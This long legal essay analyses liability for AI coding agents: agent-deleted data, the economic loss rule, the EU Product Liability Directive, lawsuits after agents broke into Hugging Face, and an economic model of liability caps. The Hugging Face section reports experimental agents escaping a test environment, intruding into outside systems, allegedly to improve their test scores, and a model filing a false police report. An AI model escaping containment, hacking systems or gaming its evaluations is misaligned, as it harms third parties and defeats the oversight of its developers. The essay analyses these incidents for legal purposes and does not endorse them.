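The preamble addresses two of the arguments providers are most likely to make. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so Anthropic could not rely on the warning in its terms. And a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. These points don't make every error a defect, and a provider could still argue that the public doesn't expect an agent to be perfect. That argument might succeed if the agent renamed a file badly, but it would probably fail if the agent permanently deleted a folder when it could easily have asked first.

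A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. No court has decided whether all copies of one version of an agent count as a series, but if they do, the first successful claim would make later ones much easier.

### The economic loss rule

Even if the agent is a defective product, American law may not compensate for what it destroyed. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer can't use tort law to recover purely financial loss from a disappointing product. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the charterers of four oil tankers sued over turbines that had damaged only themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that warranties exist to cover a product's failure to work properly, and that a buyer who wants more protection can bargain for it and pay a higher price.

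The rule doesn't apply when the product injures someone or damages "other property". If a turbine explodes and destroys the cargo, the cargo's owner can sue in tort. Some courts also make exceptions for fraud and for special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder for lost profits even though they had no contract, because the builder's slow work on the premises was bound to hurt the restaurant. The same court took a narrower view in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), holding that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover in negligence for income they lost when customers left the area, because the leak had not injured them or their property.

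The owner of a database that an agent destroys can claim the cost of rebuilding it if the database counts as property, because the agent has then damaged something other than itself. If data is only information, the owner has suffered a purely financial loss.

#### How courts treat data

Most of the relevant decisions come from disputes over insurance or misappropriated files, and they reach different conclusions. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), customers had complained that a new version of AOL's software damaged other programs and data on their computers. AOL's insurance covered damage to "tangible property", and a federal appeals court held that software and data were not tangible. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire*, decided the same year, a company had lost its database through human error during an update. A California appeals court held that the company's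 insurance covered only physical loss, which did not include losing stored information when the equipment was undamaged.

New York's highest court treated data more like ordinary belongings in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual* (2007). An insurance agent lost access to his customer records and personal emails when Nationwide took back its computers. The court let him sue for conversion, the tort of wrongly taking or controlling someone's property, and saw no good reason to distinguish electronic records from paper ones.

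The insurance cases interpret policies that required tangible or physical damage, so they weaken PocketOS's position less than they seem to. A product liability court is free to recognise intangible property. But *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994) and *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995) are more relevant. In both, a federal appeals court applied the economic loss rule to a business whose computer system had failed and lost data, and rejected its tort claims.

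The systems those businesses had bought also held their data, so a court could see the loss as part of one product's failure. PocketOS bought an agent from one company and kept its database with another, so the database looks much more like other property. Jason Lemkin's position would be weaker because Replit supplied both the agent and the database. In contract, however, Lemkin had the better argument that his lost data was a direct loss.

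Even if a court treats lost data as "other property," the tort claim might still fail. In *Grams v. Milk Products* (2005), calves died after farmers fed them a milk substitute that allegedly lacked the right nutrients. The calves were other property, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court barred the tort claim because buyers of animal feed could have dealt with the risk of sick animals in their contract. Data loss is the same kind of risk for buyers of a coding agent, and Anysphere's terms mention it. Other states define other property more broadly, so a business's chance of recovering damages in tort for a destroyed database may depend on where it sues.

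### Destroyed data under the Directive

The European Union's Directive makes the destruction or corruption of data a separate kind of damage, which avoids the argument over property. The preamble gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example and includes the cost of recovering them. Under this approach, it matters little how the loss is classified. Sweden's implementing bill treats lost data as purely financial loss but still provides compensation for it, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament.

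But the protection is narrow. Only natural persons can claim, though an insurer that has paid a person's loss can take over the claim. Article 6 covers only data "not used for professional purposes", and under the preamble any professional use excludes the data, even if the owner also uses it privately. Physical property loses protection only if the owner uses it exclusively for work. If a defective agent ruined a laptop that a translator used for both work and family matters, the translator could claim for the laptop but not for a file used for both.

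If the lost data is private, the Directive covers all the resulting material loss. The old rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, and many home users' losses would have been smaller than that. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the new rules drop this threshold. Distress over lost photographs counts only if national law compensates for it. If the owner can restore the files from a backup for free, there is no material loss.

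The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss unless it results from one of the listed kinds of damage. If an agent deletes a person's tax records, the cost of restoring them may be recoverable, but €2,000 sent to the wrong bank account is not recoverable under the Directive.

### Contract terms, evidence and defences

For damage that the Directive does cover, Article 15 prohibits any contract term that excludes or limits the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A consumer doesn't have to show that a cap is unfair or that the provider was grossly negligent to overcome it. National law can't set a cap either. A clause choosing California law would rarely help the provider. Under EU rules, the law of the victim's home country normally governs a product liability claim if the product was on sale there, and consumers can't agree to a different law before the damage occurs.

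The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union's Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and reports of earlier deletions. The court presumes that the product was defective if the provider refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. Emptying a photo folder that the agent was asked to sort could well count as an obvious malfunction.

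A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect was likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and states that claimants need not explain how an AI system works. The provider can rebut each presumption.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was software or an update within its control. Providers could rarely use this defence because they run their models on their own servers and replace them often.

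A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the most advanced knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. After several well-publicised deletions, a provider would struggle to argue that the general danger was undiscoverable, but it could argue that the particular flaw in its model was undiscoverable. Courts will have to decide how specifically to define a defect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. The maker of a component has a separate defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product, so Anthropic could point to weak guardrails in Cursor.

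The user's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. Turning off approvals would be relevant, and keeping no backup might be too. Another company's fault doesn't reduce the award. If a storage service had also failed to ask for confirmation, the agent's manufacturer would still owe the user the full amount and would have to seek a contribution from the service.

### Free and open-source agents

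The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who post an agent's code in a public repository aren't liable under it. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does taking personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The Directive would probably cover Cline, which publishes its agent's code but also runs a business around it.

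A company that builds volunteers' code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code, while the volunteers are not. This gives the company a reason to test free components before selling them. But people who download a free agent directly and connect it to a paid model could sue only the model provider, who would blame the free software.

### When the rules apply and where

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, changed from 9 December by a correction in May 2026. The 1985 rules, which don't mention data, continue to apply to older products. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the 1985 rules cover software supplied without a physical product.

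The cut-off may matter less for agents than it seems to, because under the preamble a substantially modified product counts as newly available from the date of the change, even if the change is a software update. If a vendor replaces the model inside an agent in January 2027, a user could argue that the agent has become a new product. To qualify as a substantial modification, an update would generally have to change the product's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also alter or increase the danger. A minor fix wouldn't meet this test, but an update that let a chatbot delete files plausibly would.

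Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. With fewer than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had draft laws. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

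Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late.

A country's delay in implementing the Directive can deprive a consumer of a claim against the company. The Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that individuals can't enforce a directive against a private company. If an agent wiped a family's files in Madrid before Spain had implemented the Directive, a Spanish court would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. If that still left the family without a claim, they might have to seek compensation from the Spanish state for its delay.

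Great Britain is not bound by the Directive and still uses a 1987 law based on the previous one. Northern Ireland must implement the new rules by the same deadline as EU members, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A user in Belfast could therefore gain a product liability claim for lost files, while a user in Leeds would have to rely on consumer contract law.

### The four incidents under the Directive

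All four deletions happened before the new rules apply. Even if they had happened in Germany in 2027, with an agent released that year, the people who lost data would probably have had no claim.

| Incident | Who lost the data | What the data was for | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Jason Lemkin | Business contacts in a trial application | Almost certainly not |
| DataTalks.Club | Alexey Grigorev | Running a course platform | Probably not |
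| PocketOS | A company | Running car rental businesses | No |
| Law professor | William Baude | Teaching | No |

The people taking Grigorev's courses come closest to having a claim under the Directive, because they are natural persons and some may have done the homework purely out of interest. The Directive doesn't specify whose use of the data matters, so a student could argue that the homework was private even though Grigorev used the same records for work. But lost homework rarely has a price, and AWS restored it within a day.

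PocketOS meets neither condition, because it is a company and its data was professional. The same is true of almost any firm that gives a coding agent access to its live systems. EU lawmakers excluded professional data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, so the ban on liability caps doesn't cover the losses that coding agents are most likely to cause. If Baude had lost family letters instead of lecture notes, the Directive would have covered the cost of recovering them, but he would have had little or nothing to claim because Dropbox had kept earlier versions.

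## Claims by third parties and governments, who never accepted the terms

A contract binds only those who agree to it. A company whose server an agent breaks into has not accepted the provider's liability cap, its arbitration clause or its statement that the user is responsible for the agent's actions. The company can therefore seek its whole loss from the provider, if the law recognises its claim. The customer may still have to pay, because providers' terms often require customers to indemnify the provider against third parties' claims.

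Some third parties have accepted a company's terms for another reason. In 2024 a man sued Disney after his wife died of an allergic reaction to a meal at one of its resorts. Disney argued that he had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it. An AI provider could make the same argument against a victim who has a chatbot account, but a court would probably be sceptical if the break-in had nothing to do with that account.

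Governments are harder to bind with license terms. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court let a federal agency sue an employer on behalf of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency had not agreed to arbitrate. By the same reasoning, a state can sue a provider for deceiving customers even if those customers gave up their right to bring a class action.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

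In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had left off the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous cyber activity. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. One of the lawsuits that followed alleges that the agents were looking for data that would improve their test scores (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

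OpenAI ran these agents itself, chose their task and built the environment that was supposed to contain them. It therefore has no user to hold responsible under its service terms and no customer to ask for an indemnity.

Anthropic described four similar intrusions by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

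### The suit under California's computer crime law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly enter a computer system without permission and take or use its data. The section also lets the system's owner sue for compensation, including the cost of checking what the intruder changed.

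LASST doesn't own the system, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a separate claim over almost any unlawful business practice. To sue, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST alleges that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

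In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, which had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. LASST has spent fewer hours, and OpenAI could argue that explaining AI incidents to the public is LASST's ordinary work. The argument about lost hours is plausible but could fail, and then the court would not need to consider whether OpenAI broke the hacking law.

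LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes two theories, one of which is that the agents themselves knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems. LASST cites a report by the research nonprofit METR, according to which some of the agents had produced text calling the conduct "out of scope and unethical". But a court would have to treat a program's output as a company's knowledge, which has little precedent.

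The other theory is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Someone is willfully blind if they strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the attack began. LASST has a serious case if staff resumed the tests believing that agents would probably escape again. If they thought they had fixed the problem, they were at most careless, which section 502 doesn't punish.

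LASST wants legal fees and an order barring OpenAI from knowingly entering computer systems without authorization. It isn't seeking damages, which private claimants can't recover under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the intrusion a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

Hugging Face could bring a stronger claim because it owns the systems and has losses of its own, but it has not joined the suit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed Hugging Face's inaction to "structural reasons". Section 502 gives an owner three years to sue, so Hugging Face could still sue.

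### The suit for public nuisance and unfair competition

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued OpenAI in the same court as LASST. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the intrusion, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

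The state's allegations go well beyond the Hugging Face attack. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and calls the result "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that other targets included Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

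#### Deception

Bonta's claim under the Unfair Competition Law is based partly on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Bonta alleges that these statements misled customers and the public. To win on this point, the state needs to show that the statements were likely to deceive people. It doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, so it avoids LASST's main difficulty.

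The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million people who saw a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. California courts have allowed large counts. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

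#### Public nuisance

Under California's Civil Code, a public nuisance is a condition that interferes with health, comfort or the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. Classic examples are a blocked road and a factory that pollutes a river. Courts require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and they can order whoever is responsible to end it.

OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company is not an injury to a community. Bonta answers that the nuisance is the continuing danger OpenAI's testing creates for any computer connected to the internet. The 80 losses of control support that argument, though the state will have to show how many of them affected anyone outside OpenAI.

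Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches beyond land and pollution. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The trial court had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a cleanup fund, but the appeals court reduced the number of homes it had to cover. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids, partly because a manufacturer doesn't control its products after selling them. That reasoning wouldn't help OpenAI much here, since it had sold nothing and was running the agents itself.

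#### OpenAI's reply and the state of the cases

Pusateri said the state's suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri said OpenAI was engaging constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

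Both cases are at an early stage, and neither seems to have produced a ruling. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's first response to the state was probably not yet due in early December. OpenAI can begin by arguing that the state would not be entitled to a remedy even if every allegation were true.

| Claimant | Claim | What it could win |
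|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (has not sued) | Unauthorized access under section 502, or negligence | Compensation for its losses |
| LASST | Unfair competition, based partly on section 502 | An injunction and legal fees |
| California | Public nuisance and unfair competition | An injunction, civil penalties and OpenAI's profits from the practices |

Neither pending suit seeks compensation for Hugging Face, but both could seriously affect OpenAI, because an injunction might restrict how it tests its models.

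A third suit addresses the complaint about singling out OpenAI. On 12 November, four nonprofits, whose lawyers include LASST, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several of the companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly submitted to the Philadelphia police. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge would probably hesitate to impose an industry-wide halt under a consumer protection statute.

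### The defence that the AI acted on its own

LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which since 1 January 2026 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI they developed, modified or used "autonomously caused the harm".

Section 1714.46 prevents a court from treating an AI agent as an independent wrongdoer. Without it, a provider could borrow an argument from cases about people. If a homeowner lends a ladder to a neighbour, who uses it to burgle someone else's house, the homeowner is usually not liable, because the neighbour's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. A provider might argue the same about an agent's decision to break out of a test.

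The section doesn't make anyone liable, however. The claimant must still prove every part of an ordinary claim, and the section expressly preserves several arguments for the defendant.

- **Causation.** A provider can show that something else caused the harm, such as a hardware fault or an outsider who took control of the agent.
- **Foreseeability.** A provider can argue that nobody could have anticipated this kind of harm. OpenAI would find that difficult, since Bonta alleges that it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
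- **Comparative fault.** A provider can ask the court to assign part of the blame to someone else, including the victim. The agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face had been careless with them.

A defendant can also raise any other defence the law allows. If the customer sues, those defences would include the contract's liability cap, because section 1714.46 doesn't mention contracts.

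LASST and Bonta both object to making potential victims pay for their own protection. Bonta argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to guard against AI companies' unsafe experiments. LASST calls OpenAI's approach an unfair way of "externalizing the harms", and points to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The objection has some merit when the attack comes from a company's own test. But every server on the internet already needs protection from criminals, and a court could reasonably expect its owner to replace a leaked password.

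Section 1714.46 may also leave a gap in cases under section 502, the hacking law. If OpenAI says that no employee knew about the break-in, it is denying a fact that LASST must prove rather than raising a defence. LASST could answer that this denial amounts to the defence that section 1714.46 forbids. OpenAI probably has the better reading, because the legislature did not change section 502's knowledge requirement.

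### Negligence claims by outsiders

An outsider suing for negligence doesn't need to prove that the defendant acted knowingly. California generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, and courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons. A company that tests hacking software on systems that could reach the internet can easily foresee that the software could harm outsiders.

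The allegations about the weeks before the attack would be good evidence that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Agents had already escaped, and a longer pause in testing would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm. OpenAI could point out that its competitors had similar failures, which would help its defense but not decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried suitable radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

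The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle, because most of Hugging Face's losses were probably the costs of investigating the attack and securing its systems. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its servers. A claim under section 502 avoids that dispute because the statute expressly covers investigation costs, but Hugging Face would again have to prove knowledge. An outsider may therefore have a choice between a claim that is easier to prove and one that clearly covers the cost of investigating.

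### When reasonable care leaves a risk

Negligence law leaves outsiders to bear any losses that careful testing would not have prevented. In a hypothetical example, a lab's tests cause outsiders an average of $10 million in losses a year. Better containment would cost $2 million and reduce the losses to $4 million, and preventing the rest would cost another $6 million. Hand's formula requires the lab to spend the first $2 million, because that saves $6 million, but not the next $6 million, which would save only $4 million. A lab that follows this rule counts as careful, so outsiders absorb the remaining $4 million a year from tests that they gain little from and never agreed to.

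Under strict liability, the lab would have to pay that $4 million. The closest existing rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. American courts generally apply it if an activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

OpenAI's public reply could help a claimant here. If the problem affects every major lab, as the company says, care alone may not prevent it, which is one of the conditions for strict liability. Bonta's account would better support a negligence claim, because he alleges that OpenAI left out proper safeguards and oversight that were available. A claimant can plead both theories and see which one the evidence supports. Florida did so in a suit over ChatGPT that it filed in June, before the intrusion. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public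 safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the suit's claims.

The theory requires physical harm, so it is a poor fit for Hugging Face, which lost control of data and credentials. It would suit a case in which an agent shut down a hospital's equipment or part of the power grid. A good policy argument against the theory is that making labs pay for every accident could discourage hacking tests that protect the public, since labs run them partly to discover dangerous abilities before release. Labs might isolate their tests better, but they might also test less.

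A product liability claim normally requires that the maker put the product on the market. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the experimental model as "released" by OpenAI. Bonta's complaint instead describes an internal test, which seems more accurate and would make a product liability claim over this intrusion difficult.

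### If a customer had launched the agent

Suppose a freelance programmer asks a commercial AI agent to collect prices from a supplier's website. The agent finds a password and uses it to enter the supplier's internal systems, which costs the supplier $50,000. The supplier never accepted the terms of the agent's provider, so it can sue the freelancer, the provider or both.

Section 1714.46 covers people who use AI as well as those who develop it, so neither defendant could blame the agent's autonomy. The freelancer could still blame the model's behaviour, and the provider could blame the freelancer's instructions and the permissions. The provider would be in a better position than OpenAI is now, because it didn't choose the task, its production filters were presumably on, and it had no chance to watch this job.

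The hacking law would do little for the supplier. The freelancer didn't know the agent would use the password, and the provider didn't know the job existed. If neither was willfully blind, it may be that nobody made the unauthorized entry "knowingly". The supplier would have to rely on negligence and persuade the court that its loss was more than financial.

If the victim won, California's rules on shared fault would help it collect. Defendants who share the blame for an injury are each liable for the victim's full economic damages, whatever their own share. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the freelancer and 30% on the provider, the victim could collect all of its economic damages from the provider.

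| Step | Provider's net cost | Freelancer's net cost |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier collects everything from the provider | $50,000 | $0 |
| The provider recovers the freelancer's 70% share | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| The provider enforces an indemnity for the rest | $0 | $50,000 |

California's limit on indemnities for active negligence might block the last step. And if the freelancer has only $10,000, the provider ends up paying $40,000 regardless of its terms. Unlike a cap on the provider's liability to the customer, an indemnity protects the provider only up to the amount the customer can pay.

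*Mobley v. Workday* (2024) shows that people affected by a company's use of software can bring claims directly against the vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools, and none hired him. He alleged that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California allowed his case against Workday to continue, but did not decide whether it was liable, on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday and so made it their agent in the legal sense. However, the discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, and the supplier in the example has no comparable statute to rely on.

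The state's nuisance claim would be weaker, because a provider has less control over an agent that a customer runs, much as Johnson & Johnson had no control over opioids it had already sold. California's lead paint ruling could still apply if the provider had promoted a use it knew was dangerous.

A state could seek penalties for deception from a vendor that advertised guardrails its own tests showed to be unreliable, even if every customer had accepted a disclaimer and a liability cap. PocketOS's complaint about Cursor's advertised guardrails is the kind of evidence a state would look for, although the state would need many more examples.

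LASST's proposed injunction might also reach agents that customers launch. It would bar OpenAI from knowingly entering systems "through artificial intelligence agents that they develop, deploy, modify, or use". Read literally, that includes an OpenAI agent running on a customer's laptop, because OpenAI developed it. But OpenAI would violate the order only if it knew about the access, and it rarely knows what a particular customer's agent is doing. The order would matter more if OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly showed agents breaking into systems and the company left the product unchanged.

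## The argument that disclaimers weaken the incentive to build safer agents

When an agent deletes a customer's database, the provider's terms usually leave most of the loss with the customer. This seems to give providers too little reason to make their agents safer. The argument has five premises:

1. Providers can prevent some destructive actions more cheaply than customers can.
2. The terms leave providers bearing little of the loss.
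3. Customers can't see the risk well enough to choose safer agents or pay less for risky ones.
4. Nothing else, such as reputation or regulation, makes up the difference.
5. Liability would produce safer agents, and not merely higher prices, withdrawn features or endless confirmation prompts.

The argument needs all five. For example, if fear of bad publicity already made providers careful enough, their contracts would affect who pays for a deletion but not how often deletions happen.

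### A model of what a provider spends on safety

Economists often analyse accidents with a model that Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, helped to develop. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *liability for accidents* (2008) sets out the simplest version, in which only one side can prevent the accident. That side spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident causes a loss of L, the best x for society minimises x + p(x)·L. A company that has to pay for the whole loss would minimise the same total, so it chooses the same x.

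A cap on damages changes the company's sum but not society's. If the provider bears only a share s of the loss, it chooses x to minimise

x + s·p(x)·L.

A provider that bears only a share s of its customers' losses stops spending on safety when another dollar would prevent less than 1/s dollars of loss. With a $1,200 cap on a $50,000 loss, s is 2.4%. The provider then profits from a precaution only if each dollar spent prevents more than about $42 of customers' losses, while society gains if each dollar prevents more than $1.

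Suppose a safeguard costs $150,000 a year and prevents five deletions that would each cost a customer $50,000. It is worth $250,000 to society, a net gain of $100,000. But under the cap, it saves the provider only $6,000 in damages (5 × $1,200). The provider has a financial reason to build it only if deletions also cost it business. If R is the profit it loses from each incident, the safeguard pays when

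5 × ($1,200 + R) ≥ $150,000,

which means that R must be at least $28,800. Twelve customers on a $200-a-month plan pay that much in a year.

### Who can prevent a deletion most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party will then prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

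The customer may be the cheapest cost avoider when an agent deletes a database. Suppose 1,000 customers each give an agent access to live data worth $50,000, and the agent deletes five customers' data a year. Each customer could keep a separate copy for $100 a year, which would reduce the loss from a deletion to $2,000. The copies and the remaining losses would cost customers a total of $110,000 a year. The provider's safeguard would prevent every deletion but cost $150,000.

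| Customers | Deletions a year | Provider's safeguard | Customers' backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | Costs $150,000, saves $250,000 | Cost $100,000, save $240,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | Costs $150,000, saves $2.5 million | Cost $1 million, save $2.4 million |

Backups are the better investment with 1,000 customers, but the safeguard is far better with 10,000, because the provider writes the software once while every new customer needs another backup. Popular agents have many more users than that, which is a good reason to accept the first premise for safeguards built into the software, such as holding an irreversible command for approval.

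These figures overstate the safeguard's advantage for customers who would keep backups even without an agent. Many would, because backups also protect against failed disks and employees' mistakes, and for them the safeguard prevents a loss of only $2,000. However, a backup doesn't stop an agent from breaking into someone else's system, and PocketOS's clients would have had problems that Saturday even if the company's newest backup had been a day old.

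A host may be able to prevent some losses more cheaply than either the provider or the customer. Railway's delay on deletions protects its customers from mistakes by any agent or person. If only the agent's provider had to pay for losses, the host would have no reason to add such a delay.

### How much of the loss the provider expects to pay

A court may refuse to enforce a cap, so a provider can't be sure that it will pay only $1,200. But that risk would have to be large to justify building the safeguard. If the provider pays $50,000 when a customer defeats the cap and nothing otherwise, the safeguard pays for itself only if customers succeed in at least three of the five cases.

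Legal fees somewhat strengthen the incentive to build safer agents. In their survey of the theory, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, Daughety and Reinganum (2010) point out that preventing an accident also avoids the cost of litigating it. A provider therefore benefits from preventing accidents even if it expects to win the resulting lawsuits. But a customer whose claim is worth at most $1,200 will rarely sue.

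A large provider might build the safeguard despite the cap. If the agent deletes data at the same rate for 25,000 customers, there will be 125 deletions a year, and paying $1,200 for each would total $150,000. Having more customers helps only if the precaution has a fixed cost. Having a second model check every command adds a cost for each command, so each dollar spent must still prevent $42 of losses to pay for itself, however many customers the provider has. The calculation also assumes that every customer collects the full $1,200, which the terms' other exclusions may prevent.

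The premise is weaker for larger customers. A business paying $3,000 a month might have a $36,000 liability cap. Preventing five deletions would then save the provider $180,000, more than the safeguard costs, but only if the contract doesn't also exclude liability for lost data.

### Whether informed customers would pay for safety anyway

The model of accidents described above assumes that the victim is a stranger, like a pedestrian hit by a car, whereas a customer can refuse to buy. The British economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people could bargain at no cost, they would agree on the efficient precautions whichever side the law held liable.

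*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies similar reasoning to a chainsaw. If buyers understand that a $25 guard will save them $100 in accident losses, they will pay $25 more for a chainsaw that has one, so the manufacturer will add the guard even if it owes nothing for injuries.

With 1,000 customers, the agent's safeguard costs $150 per customer and saves each an average of $250 a year. If the provider charges $200 more for the safer agent, its profit rises by $50,000 and the average customer is $50 better off, even if the contract disclaims all liability.

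Daughety and Reinganum give a more general version. Informed customers subtract the losses they expect to bear from what they will pay. The firm therefore takes those losses into account along with its production costs and its own liability. A disclaimer moves a loss from the firm to the customer, but the total stays the same. In this idealised market, the best rule is no liability, because it avoids the cost of lawsuits.

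#### When customers can't tell which agent is safer

This reply fails if customers can't see how much care each provider takes. A provider can't charge more for a safer agent if it can't show that the agent is safer, so in Daughety and Reinganum's analysis the provider takes only the minimum care.

Disclaimers can weaken the incentive to build safer agents even when users know that agents are risky in general. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, imagines diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning but not which restaurants are worse. A restaurant couldn't charge more for taking extra care, so it would have no reason to take it. Users of agents are in much the same position, because news reports show that deletions happen but not how often each product causes them.

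Testing is of limited help because deletions are rare. Suppose one agent causes a harmful deletion once in 100,000 tasks and a rival causes them twice as often. A company that tried each on 5,000 tasks would have a 95% chance of seeing no deletions from the safer agent and a 90% chance of seeing none from the rival. A provider can combine reports from all its customers. It also replaces its models often enough that last year's experience may no longer apply.

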